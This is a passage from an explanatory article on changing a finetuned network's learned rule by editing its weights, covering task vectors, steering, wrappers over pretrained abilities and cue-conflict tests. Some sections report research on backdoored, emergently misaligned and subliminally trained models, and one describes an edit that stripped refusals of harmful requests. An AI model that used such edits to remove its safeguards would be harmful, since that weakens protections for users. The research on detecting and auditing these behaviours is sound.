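# Editing the learned behaviour of finetuned networks by changing their weights

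## What does it mean to edit a finetuned network's learned rule?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large collection of stored numbers, called its weights. Developers train a network by running it on examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce the errors. Many networks are trained at least twice, first on broad data to produce a general model and later on narrower data to adapt that model to some purpose. The later training is called finetuning. It can also teach the network a rule of behaviour that nobody wanted, because narrow data often fits several rules equally well. The usual remedy is to train the network again. In weight editing, someone instead works out which weights to change and by how much, then changes them directly.

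It is fairly easy to change a network's outputs on a handful of test inputs by editing its weights, but harder to change the rule that produces those outputs or to show that the rule has changed.

### Weights, activations and adapters

A network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, and a weight is the strength of a connection between two of them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, explains. A picture or a sentence enters as a list of numbers. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new list and passes it on. These intermediate lists are the network's activations. The main step inside a layer is

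h′ = Wh + b

where h is the incoming list, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants, the biases, which training also sets. Between such steps the network applies a fixed non-linear function. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations differ for every input.

Pretraining is the broad first round of training. For a large language model, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model. Finetuning continues the training on a chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. Here, "untuned model" means the network just before the finetuning in question, even if its developer had already adapted it for an earlier purpose.

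*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a finetuning method that freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same dimensions as W. The adapted layer uses W + BA. The rank of the adapter, BA, is the number of independent directions in which it can change the layer's output. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter contains 65,536. On GPT-3, the method reduced the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

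LoRA is based on the hypothesis that the changes finetuning makes to the weights have low rank even without a rank constraint (*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, 2026). This is only roughly true. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites work by Biderman and colleagues on Meta's language model Llama-2-7B, in which the update from full finetuning needed 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter to account for 90% of its variance. An adapter still has a practical advantage for an editor, because until someone merges it into W, it contains everything that the finetuning changed, and deleting it restores the untuned model.

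### Three ways to change a finished model

The familiar way to change a finetuned network's learned rule is to train it further. The developer picks new examples, and an optimiser computes small corrections to the weights from the network's errors on them. The developer has little control over how the network comes to fit the examples.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, at some layer. It leaves the stored weights unchanged, so the original behaviour returns when the operator stops adding the vector.

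A weight edit changes a network's weights directly, without an ordinary training run on the finished model. An editor may apply a formula at a chosen layer, or subtract one model's weights from another's to get a task vector, which can then be scaled and added to a model's weights. The literature often uses "editing" more loosely. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) applies the word to any intervention after pretraining, and *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) lists finetuning among the editing methods.

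Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put all three into one formula:

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Training a layer can change both its weight matrix W and its bias b, whereas a standard LoRA adapter changes only W. Adding a steering vector amounts to changing b. A change to W adds a term ΔW·h that depends on the layer's input h, while a steering vector adds the same amount for every input. Steering and editing are less distinct than their names suggest, since engineers can store some steering operations permanently in the weights.

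In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, improve the mathematics of a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without any training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Barry (2026) examined the logs in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* and found that before the edit, 93% of the model's answers repeated the same lines until they hit the length limit. After the edit, 33% hit the limit. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra found no edit that meaningfully helped.

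The edit removed something that was blocking an ability the model already had. Qwen3.5-0.8B was a released model, not one finetuned for the experiment, and the test scores do not show which of two competing rules it followed. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions about all such results that a search can find an edit that raises a benchmark score even if no person or model understands what the weights do.

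### Finding out which rule a network follows

A learned rule is the regularity that connects a network's inputs to its outputs, on unfamiliar inputs as well as on the training data. The training data alone often cannot show which rule a network has learned. If every cat in a set of photographs is indoors and every dog is outdoors, a network can sort them perfectly by animal or by surroundings. Its output for a photograph of a dog indoors shows which cue it uses. As a working definition, the learned rule is therefore what the network does when two cues that agreed in training disagree.

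*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) defines two networks as working by similar mechanisms if they are invariant to the same set of input changes. A network is invariant to an attribute of the input if changing that attribute, while holding the others fixed, does not raise its error.

Their experiment shows how badly an ordinary accuracy score can mislead. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and pasted a tiny box into 60% of the training images, with the position of the box giving away the class. They trained an image classifier on these, then finetuned it on 2,500 clean images without boxes. On clean test images it scored 75.7%, which looks like a cure. But when they put boxes back in random positions, accuracy fell to 23.6%, and when they kept an informative box and swapped the photograph behind it, the classifier still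 gave the box's class 83.4% of the time. A second classifier, which they finetuned with a method designed to break the reliance on the box, scored 74.1% on clean images, 73.4% with random boxes and 8.75% with swapped photographs. On clean images the two differ by less than two points, yet one follows the box and the other the object. (Both results come from training. Neither is a weight edit.)

Lubana and colleagues also distinguish this aim from most earlier model editing, which corrects single facts, such as who is prime minister. Changing a rule affects every input on which the old and new rules differ, while correcting a fact affects only a small set of related questions.

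Language models present the same ambiguity, though it is less clear-cut. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses finetuning on code with deliberate security holes. Every example fits both the narrow task of writing vulnerable code and the persona of a malicious actor. Nothing in the dataset distinguishes the two, so telling them apart requires other inputs on which they predict different behaviour, such as requests that don't involve code but that a malicious persona would answer differently.

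A conflict test's reliability depends on how well it separates the cues. The best-known test comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who gave images the shape of one class and the surface texture of another. The usual score, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) sets out, is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either shape or texture. This score excludes answers that match neither, so a network with 6 shape answers and 4 texture answers in 100 gets the same 0.6 as one with 60 and 40. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" also carries colour and bits of outline, that it fills the background as well as the object, and that the test forces a choice between two cues when a network may rely on a third.

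### A worked example: shape and colour

A classifier with two weights avoids these problems. Each input is a pair (shape, colour) whose entries are each 1 or −1. The classifier multiplies shape by one weight and colour by the other, then adds the results. It outputs class A if the total is positive and class B if it is negative. Shape and colour always agree in the finetuning data, where every A is (1, 1) and every B is (−1, −1).

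The untuned weights are (0.2, 0.2). Finetuning moves them to (0.3, 2.2), so the classifier now relies almost entirely on colour. The developer wanted a rule based on shape, with weights such as (2.0, 0.2). The table gives the scores of these three classifiers, then those of four attempts to repair the finetuned one.

| Classifier | Weights | Cues agree (1, 1) | Conflict (1, −1) | Conflict (−1, 1) |
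|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Finetuned | (0.3, 2.2) | 2.5 | −1.9 | 1.9 |
| Target | (2.0, 0.2) | 2.2 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Weight difference subtracted once | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracted 1.1 times | (0.19, 0) | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| Subtracted twice | (0.1, −1.8) | −1.7 | 1.9 | −1.9 |
| Constant 3.7 added to the score | (0.3, 2.2) | 6.2 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

When the cues agree, the untuned, finetuned and target classifiers all answer A, so testing on such inputs can't distinguish a colour rule from a shape rule. On the input (1, −1), where the cues disagree, the untuned classifier outputs 0, the finetuned one −1.9 and the target 1.8.

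The obvious repair is to subtract the weight change from finetuning, (0.3, 2.2) − (0.2, 0.2) = (0.1, 2.0). This restores the untuned classifier exactly, with its score of 0 on both conflicts, so it removes the colour rule without replacing it.

Subtracting slightly more than the difference helps, but subtracting much more does harm. At 1.1 times the difference, the colour weight reaches zero, and the small shape weight left over from the untuned model determines every classification, with scores about a tenth of the target's. At twice the difference, the score on (1, −1) is 1.9, slightly above the target's, but the classifier now follows colour in reverse and gets (1, 1) wrong. This edit would look successful if only the conflict results were reported.

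Adding a constant to the score, the closest equivalent to a steering vector in a model this small, also produces the desired 1.8 on (1, −1). But it gets (−1, 1) wrong because it pushes every input toward A by the same amount. Steering inside a deep network can have more varied effects because later layers transform the added vector.

### Undoing a rule and replacing it

To reach the target from the finetuned weights, the editor has to add (1.7, −2.0), which is the sum of (−0.1, −2.0), which undoes the finetuning, and (1.8, 0), which builds the shape rule. Anyone who has both stored models can compute the first part by subtraction, but the second is in neither model. It has to come from another source, such as labelled examples in which the cues conflict, another network that already classifies by shape, or an analysis that locates the weights responsible for shape within the network.

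Undoing the finetuning is enough when the untuned model already followed an acceptable rule. It fails when that model had no clear rule, as here, and it can make things worse when the model learned the bad rule before finetuning. For example, the classifiers of Lubana and colleagues learned to follow the box in their first round of training, so subtracting the second round would restore that rule and discard whatever they learned from the clean images.

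The toy classifier is easier to edit than a real network because its two weights are labelled "shape" and "colour". A real network has millions or billions of unlabelled weights, a single cue may depend on many of them, and a change in one layer alters what every later layer receives. However, real editing is easier than the example might suggest, because the editor doesn't need to find one exact set of numbers. Even in the toy classifier, any weights would work if the shape weight is positive and clearly larger in magnitude than the colour weight, whose sign doesn't matter.

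### Five tests for an edit

Studies of editing measure very different things, and a result that seems to show that a network has a new rule may show only that its output changed. These five tests make the results comparable.

1. The target behaviour appears. On inputs where the old and target rules disagree, in both directions, the edited network gives the target rule's answers, and an arbitrary edit does not. In the Qwen experiment, accuracy on practice problems was about 9% before editing and 12.5% after an edit in a random direction, as Barry reports, against 33% or more for edits along the direction tied to looping.

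2. The behaviour holds on unfamiliar inputs. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) sorts finetuned language models by what they picked up, and the list runs well beyond "the task" and "not the task": a model may have memorised the exact wording of the prompts, or may have tied a sentence pattern to a subject area. Rewording exposes such cases. Steering has a known weakness here. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, note that steering methods do well on inputs like those used to build them and give inconsistent results elsewhere.

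3. Other abilities survive. The field's word for this is locality. Ilharco and colleagues tried to make an image model forget eight tasks by training it to increase its errors on them. Average accuracy on those tasks fell from 64.8% to 3.9%, but accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test that should have stayed put, fell from 75.5% to 16.3%. Strength is usually the trouble: Xu and colleagues found, for LoRA, local weight changes and steering vectors alike, that pushing harder toward a concept eventually made the text less coherent.

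4. The old rule cannot easily be brought back. A rule may be hidden and still intact. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that finetuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over existing capabilities, which a little further training can revive. An edit might do no more than that. The way to check is to try to revive the old rule on purpose and count the examples it takes, preferably against a network that never had the rule.

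5. The change outlasts further training. This is durability, and here the later training has some ordinary purpose and nobody is trying to reverse the edit. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited five instruction-tuned language models to stop them refusing harmful requests, which cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. After routine finetuning on general data, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals, the rate was back at 61%. Yet across their experiments further training had reversed only about 0.4% of the weight change on average, so an inspection of the weights would have found the edit in place while most of its effect on refusal had gone.

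## What does finetuning do to the rules a network already has?

How an editor can change a finetuned network depends on what finetuning did to the abilities the network already had. If finetuning kept them intact and only changed how the network uses them, an editor may be able to find that change and remove it. If finetuning overwrote them, the editor must supply the missing abilities from somewhere else. Researchers have mostly found that the abilities stay intact and only their use changes, although the best-controlled evidence comes from small networks and gentle finetuning.

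### Wrappers over old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied models simple enough that the researchers knew beforehand what each could do. They built some with Tracr, a software library that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, and others on children's stories.

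In the main experiment, the model had to count how often a given letter occurred in a string. Markers at the start of each string specified the task and the letter. Pretraining covered the letters a, b and c in unequal shares. In the most lopsided version, 99.9% of the counting examples were about a, 0.1% were about b and none were about c. The finetuning examples were all about b, and a set share of them (0, 50, 80 or 100%) contained exactly one more b than a. On those strings, a model can get the right answer by counting the b's or by counting the a's and adding one.

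The rule the model learned depended on what it could already do. After the lopsided pretraining, the finetuned model was accurate only on test strings that kept the one-extra-b pattern, which suggests that it was counting a's. When pretraining had included more questions about b, the model learned to count b's and handled strings that broke the pattern, as long as some finetuning strings also broke it.

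Jain and colleagues write the finetuned computation as g(f(x)), where f is an ability learned in pretraining and g is a small transformation applied to its result. When f fits the finetuning data but is wrong for the task in general, they call g a wrapper. Here f counts the a's and g adds one. They count f as present if a linear formula can compute its answer from the activations at some layer, whether or not that answer reaches the network's output.

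They looked for the wrapper by pruning (deleting parts of the network), searching the finetuned model for the neurons whose removal most improved its counting of a's. After finetuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps), deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored accurate counting of a's, and accuracy on the b task fell correspondingly. Pruning changes stored weights without further training, so this was a weight edit that changed the finetuned network's learned rule. However, it changed the rule back to the one the network had before finetuning. No edit made the model count b's, which the finetuning task required.

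They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a layer's activations. In most settings, the probes predicted the number of a's about as well from the finetuned models as from the pretrained one, and at similar depths. Accuracy dropped only when lopsided pretraining was combined with a higher finetuning learning rate, a tenth of the pretraining rate. Probes alone are weak evidence, because a network can carry information it no longer uses. The pruning result is stronger evidence, because deleting a few neurons would be unlikely to restore the counting of a's unless the rest of the mechanism still worked. The Tracr models, whose attention patterns are easy to read, also kept attending to a after gentle finetuning on b.

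Finally, the researchers trained the old ability back in, which they call reverse finetuning, and counted the steps. When pretraining had covered b well, the model counted a's accurately again within 100 to 1,000 steps. After lopsided pretraining, it took about 3,000. A comparison model that had only learned to count b's needed 4,500, and reached perfect accuracy only at the higher learning rate. So where finetuning had added a wrapper, the surviving ability shortened the training by about a third, which is less than the abstract's "only a few gradient steps" suggests.

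The story models are closer to ordinary language models. Jain and colleagues pretrained them to write short stories with requested features, such as a plot twist or a bad ending, then finetuned them to stop writing twists. They tried three versions of the finetuning data. One only filtered out twists, and the other two, "randomisation" and "mix & match", added a further step. Then they trained each model to write twists again. The table gives the share of stories that a GPT-3.5 classifier judged to have a twist, for models finetuned at the higher learning rate.

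| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and mix & match | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering alone did not even suppress the twists very well. The fairest comparison is between the second row and the last, because both models start at 12%. After 30 steps, the model that could once write twists is at 56%, and the one that never could is at 31%. By 3,000 steps the gap has closed. The percentages fluctuate (one falls from 88% to 50%), so small differences between rows mean little.

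All these results depend on finetuning with a low learning rate. Jain and colleagues studied only learning rates well below those of pretraining, as is common practice. At the higher of their two rates, finetuning sometimes changed the underlying computation.

### The straight path between two networks

Ekdeep Singh Lubana, a joint first author of the wrapper study, also led the earlier study in which finetuning on clean images did not remove image classifiers' reliance on a pasted box. The two papers share several authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but their methods are quite different. The earlier one examines the geometry of the weights.

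Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same input changes. If I(θ) is the set of changes that do not raise the error of a network with weights θ, the condition is

I(θ₁) = I(θ₂)

Despite its name, this definition is about behaviour. Two networks can meet it even if they work quite differently inside, and whether they do depends on which changes the experimenter thought to include.

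Now draw a straight line between the two sets of weights:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t running from 0 to 1

At t = 0.5, every weight is the average of its values in the two networks. The line has a loss barrier if the error (or loss) at some point along it is higher than linear interpolation between the values at its two ends would give. If there is no barrier, the two networks are "linearly mode connected".

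Three tiny networks show how a barrier can arise. Each input has two shape features, s₁ and s₂, with values of 0 or 1. The right output is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each input also has a box feature, b, which always equals the right output in the training data. One network uses the shape features, another uses the box, and the third has the average of their weights.

| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
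|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | max(0, s₁ − s₂) | max(0, s₂ − s₁) | unit 1 + unit 2 |
| Box | max(0, b) | 0 | unit 1 |
| Halfway | max(0, 0.5s₁ − 0.5s₂ + 0.5b) | max(0, 0.5s₂ − 0.5s₁) | unit 1 + 0.5 × unit 2 |

The shape and box networks are right on all four inputs. But when s₁ = 0, s₂ = 1 and b = 1, the halfway network outputs 0.25 instead of 1. Its first unit has half a box detector and half a shape detector, which cancel on this input.

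Swapping the order of the units in one of two copies of the shape network doesn't change its behaviour, but averaging the two copies' weights gives a network that outputs 0 for every input. This barrier has nothing to do with the rule, and putting the units in matching order removes it. Swapping the units of the box network, by contrast, only moves the error to a different input.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains after the units have been matched, the two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. The intuition is that networks with the same invariances compute similar features, so averaging their matched units preserves those features, while averaging units that respond to different things can produce a unit that computes neither feature. They show that the conjecture holds for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, but the support for deeper networks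 is experimental.

Two networks can follow different rules with no loss barrier between them. In the two-weight classifier for shape and colour, the colour rule had weights (0.3, 2.2) and the shape rule had weights (2.0, 0.2). Their midpoint, (1.15, 1.2), scores 2.35 on the input (1, 1), which is between the colour rule's 2.5 and the shape rule's 2.2. There is no barrier, yet the two rules give opposite answers whenever the cues conflict. Lubana and colleagues mention the same exception for linear models, and they also found low-loss curved paths between networks that relied on different cues. A barrier is therefore evidence of different rules, but when the path is flat, the networks must be tested on inputs with conflicting cues to tell whether their rules differ.

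### Ordinary finetuning kept the old cue

Lubana and colleagues trained two standard kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures with boxes, then finetuned them for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on pictures without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, finetuning left the box rule in place. The loss on pictures with boxes stayed flat along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, and the original and finetuned networks reacted alike when the box moved.

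There were two exceptions. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the finetuned network stopped depending on the box. But large steps are likely to distort the useful features from pretraining too, so that finetuning needs nearly as much data as training from scratch. The other exception came when the box had predicted the class perfectly in the first round of training. Such a network had learned nothing about the objects, so finetuning had to build a new ability rather than redirect an old one.

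The accuracy figures show a gradual version of this. At the medium learning rate, the classifier followed the box on 83.4% of swapped photographs when 60% of the original training images had a box, and this share fell to 46.6% when 90% had one. Finetuning changed a network's rule more when the network had relied more completely on the box. At the small learning rate, the share stayed at 90% or 91% throughout.

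If the untuned and finetuned networks both follow the box and the path between their weights is flat, the networks along that path probably follow the box too. Adding only part of the weight difference to the untuned network is therefore unlikely to help.

### Connectivity-based finetuning

Lubana and colleagues turned the conjecture into a method. If networks on the far side of a barrier follow different rules, then training can deliberately push a network across one. Connectivity-based finetuning starts from the weights θ_C of a network that relies on the cue, and searches for new weights θ that minimise

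L = L_clean + L_barrier + (1/K) L_invariance

where K is the number of classes.

L_clean is the usual classification loss on a small set of images without the cue. Ordinary finetuning minimises only this loss, which can leave both the box rule and the object rule in place.

L_barrier deals with the path back to the old weights. At each step the method picks a random point on the straight line between θ and θ_C, usually somewhere near the middle, and measures the loss there on images that contain the cue. The term is the average of

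|1 − loss at the chosen point|

so it shrinks as the loss on the path climbs toward 1. The target value matters because classification loss has no upper limit, and an optimiser with orders simply to raise it could go on doing so forever.

L_invariance determines how the new network differs from the old one, since a barrier only makes them different. For each class, the method averages the activations in the network's second-to-last layer separately over images with the cue and images without it, then penalises the squared distance between the two averages. A network can make this term small by responding to a dog in the same way whether or not the picture has a box. The method needs images of both kinds, but not matched pairs of the same photograph with and without the box. Results got worse when the researchers removed either term.

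When 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images had boxes, the method almost eliminated reliance on the box. The table covers harder settings. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the colour and position of the box together encode the class. In Dominoes, the cue is a picture of clothing, joined to the photograph. The last column is the share of answers that match the cue after the photograph is swapped, so lower is better.

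| Training data with cue | Finetuning | Clean images | Informative cue | Random cue | Swapped photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 90% | Ordinary | 67.2% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | Connectivity-based | 67.9% | 72.5% | 68.1% | 13.1% |
| Dominoes, 60% | Ordinary | 77.4% | 96.8% | 43.8% | 56.1% |
| Dominoes, 60% | Connectivity-based | 72.0% | 64.9% | 67.5% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | Ordinary | 44.4% | 99.2% | 12.8% | 85.3% |
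| CIFAR-100, 60% | Connectivity-based | 42.7% | 65.0% | 36.4% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | Ordinary | 25.2% | 79.2% | 9.8% | 57.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | Connectivity-based | 28.5% | 72.9% | 23.2% | 46.0% |

On CIFAR-10 and Dominoes, the new rule is close to the target. The paper describes the resulting networks as completely invariant to the cue, which is too strong for CIFAR-100, where the classifier still gains 22 points from an informative box in the 60% setting and follows the box for nearly half of the swapped photographs in the 90% setting. The paper's method still did better than the alternatives. Retraining only the last layer, a popular low-compute repair at the time, left a CIFAR-10 classifier from the 60% setting following the box on 57.1% of swapped photographs.

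Connectivity-based finetuning is a training method rather than a weight edit, because it runs an optimiser on the finished network and uses the weight geometry only as a term in the loss. It shows that finetuning can replace a learned rule with a chosen one in a working network and keep most of the network's accuracy. It doesn't show whether a direct calculation on the weights can do the same.

### What happens to individual neurons

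These networks were tiny by 2026 standards, and neither study shows which parts of a large language model change during finetuning. Recent work examines single neurons, although researchers had largely given up on understanding language models that way.

The neurons in question sit in a transformer's MLP layers, the blocks that process each position in the text separately. Neuron i computes a single number, aᵢ, from its input and multiplies it by a fixed list of numbers, dᵢ, which is part of the stored weights. The layer's output is the sum of these products:

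a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

The model adds this sum to the residual stream, the running list of activations that every layer reads from and writes to. Each neuron therefore works like a small built-in steering vector whose strength depends on the context.

The old objection to interpreting single neurons was that each one fires on many unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look instead at what a neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most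 layers. Two weeks earlier, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) from the interpretability company Goodfire had concluded that neurons are sparse and predictable, and that they can be described concisely.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap concluded that finetuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. They compared finetuned models with their untuned versions neuron by neuron, which researchers can do if neurons have stable meanings, and found the neurons behind the trained behaviours. The models were of three kinds, all deliberately given an odd behaviour. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Some showed emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The rest came from subliminal learning, in which a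 model picks up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. The comparison also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

This fits the wrapper finding, since finetuning again seems to build little from scratch. A wrapper is an addition, and deleting it in the counting models left the old ability working. But a reused neuron still has its original job, so deleting it may damage whatever the untuned model used it for. It might be safer to change when the neuron fires and leave what it writes alone. An editor is also unlikely to find the whole behaviour in one place, as the first of the two posts reports that making a model get even a single fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Even if an editor locates the neurons behind a behaviour, it remains an open question whether changing them would install a chosen rule.

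### Readable traces of narrow finetuning

Narrow finetuning also changes a network's activations on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran untuned and finetuned models on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), they subtracted the untuned activations from the finetuned ones at a middle layer and averaged the differences across samples. The average difference at each position, δ, is a list of numbers that describes how finetuning shifts the activations there.

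They interpreted δ in two main ways. First, they inserted it into a neutral prompt and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, the most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they used δ as a steering vector. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model finetuned on risky financial advice responded under steering with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

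Minder and colleagues tested 33 such models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and the others showed emergent misalignment, subliminal learning or a habit of keeping a word secret in a guessing game. GPT-5 was asked to identify the purpose of each model's finetuning. It was given δ's tokens and steered outputs, and could try five test prompts of its own. It identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the models, compared with 39% without the tokens and steered outputs, even with 50 test prompts. Other language models graded the answers, and the choice of grader made little difference to the results.

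The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing "cakes" all the time, whatever the input. To test this, the researchers replaced the finetuned activations with the untuned ones, but only along the direction of δ:

h_new = P h_untuned + (I − P) h_finetuned

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. On the finetuning data, loss rose in all three models tested, so the shift had been helping there. On ordinary text it fell for a Qwen and a Llama model, so there the shift had been doing harm. The Gemma model was an exception, probably because finetuning had changed its activations so much that inserting untuned ones along any direction disrupted it.

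A shift that is the same for every input, like the constant added to the shape-and-colour classifier, is easy to find but is not the learned rule itself. Minder and colleagues also mixed ordinary web text into the finetuning data. One part web text to ten parts finetuning data weakened the traces considerably, and at equal parts GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the finetuning. The Llama model learned the false facts less well as a result, but the effect was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models, which largely retained the false facts after most of the trace had gone. An edit that only cancelled δ could therefore remove the most visible sign of finetuning and leave much of what the model had learned.

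### From narrow models to broad post-training

Commercial assistants get their character from broad post-training, in which developers tune a base model on many kinds of task at once. Researchers prefer narrowly finetuned models for experiments because they know what those models learned. The traces depend heavily on how broad the training is. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after chat tuning. Vision-language models adapted to a specialist field fell in between, with weaker but partly detectable traces.

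They also compared base models with chat models that had then been narrowly finetuned, so the difference included both rounds of training. GPT-5 identified the purpose of the narrow finetuning about as well as before. The small amount of narrow training at the end had masked the much larger effect of chat tuning. Success at finding or editing a narrowly trained behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the same method would work on a trait that arose during broad training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how easily models built for such experiments can be interpreted depends strongly on the training method.

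The finding about neurons needs the same caution. It comes from models with backdoors, emergent misalignment or subliminal preferences, and Minder and colleagues found their unusually strong traces in models of the last two kinds. The idea that training redirects what is already there has wider support. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) describes finetuning as repurposing a language model's representations, and *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) attributes several biases to a cue-routing mechanism that exists after pretraining and that post-training only tunes. But "reuse" can mean anything from a wrapper of a few neurons to a slight retuning of thousands, and an editor would have to approach those two cases very differently.

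Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of experimental models, as long as the model still learns the intended behaviour. The same advice would suit anyone testing a weight edit, because an edit that works by cancelling a constant shift could do well on a model trained only on cake recipes but have almost nothing to cancel in an assistant.

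## Can adding and subtracting weight differences change a learned rule?

An editor who has copies of a model from before and after finetuning doesn't need to find the neurons or activations behind a learned rule. Everything that finetuning changed, wherever it sits in the network, is in the task vector

τ = θ_finetuned − θ_untuned

and the edit adds some multiple of it to a model:

θ′ = θ + λτ

The number λ sets the strength and direction of the edit. The vector can also be applied to a third model with the same architecture. In nearly all experiments so far, that model has also had the same pretrained ancestor.

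Adding and subtracting weight differences works well for combining skills and for weakening them. There is much less evidence that it can replace one rule with another. This is partly because Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced the method, mostly edited models that had not been finetuned, and most later studies copied their set-up.

### Addition, negation and analogy

Ilharco and colleagues worked mainly with CLIP, an image classifier that compares a picture with written class names, so it needs no new output weights for a new task. They finetuned a separate copy on each of eight tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, traffic signs, car models and satellite photographs, and computed a task vector for each.

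Adding the weight differences of several finetuned models combines them into one model, which for two tasks has weights θ_untuned + λ(τ₁ + τ₂). Models built from two differences kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of copies finetuned for a single task. On the same measure, the best model built from all eight tasks' differences reached 91.2%, while a model trained on the eight tasks together reached 99.4%.

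Negation subtracts a vector to make the model worse at something. In the largest CLIP model, it cut average accuracy on the eight tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. With a random vector of the same size, the average on the eight tasks was 60.9%. The ImageNet loss was small by design, because the researchers chose the largest λ that kept at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. Within that limit, the effect varied a lot between tasks. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 2.7% on handwritten digits, but only from 68.3% to 50.8% on scenes.

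For text, they finetuned the language model GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model. They then generated 1,000 passages from a prompt meant to invite toxicity, "I don't care if this is controversial". The share that an automatic classifier labelled toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Ordinary finetuning on non-toxic comments did slightly worse, with 1.8% of passages toxic and a perplexity of 17.2. Subtraction had a weaker effect on the smallest GPT-2 model, where the toxic share fell from 3.7% to 2.5%.

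Analogy combines three vectors to approximate a fourth:

τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

Suppose someone wants a model that judges whether Yelp reviews are positive but has labels only for Amazon reviews. They can take the vector for judging Amazon reviews and add the difference between a vector from unlabelled Yelp text and one from unlabelled Amazon text. With the smallest version of T5, another language model, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, about half of what training on labelled Yelp reviews would have gained. With the largest version, accuracy rose from 95.0% to 95.1%.

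Another analogy looks more impressive, but its reported scores don't show whether the edited model singled out kings. The researchers taught one copy of CLIP to label pictures of queens "something", and taught two other copies to do the same for men and for women. They then combined the vectors as queen + (man − woman). The largest edited model gave that label to every picture of a king, but the scores cover only kings and ImageNet pictures. All three copies had learned to call some kind of person "something", so the edited model may well have given queens the same label.

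### A finetuned starting point

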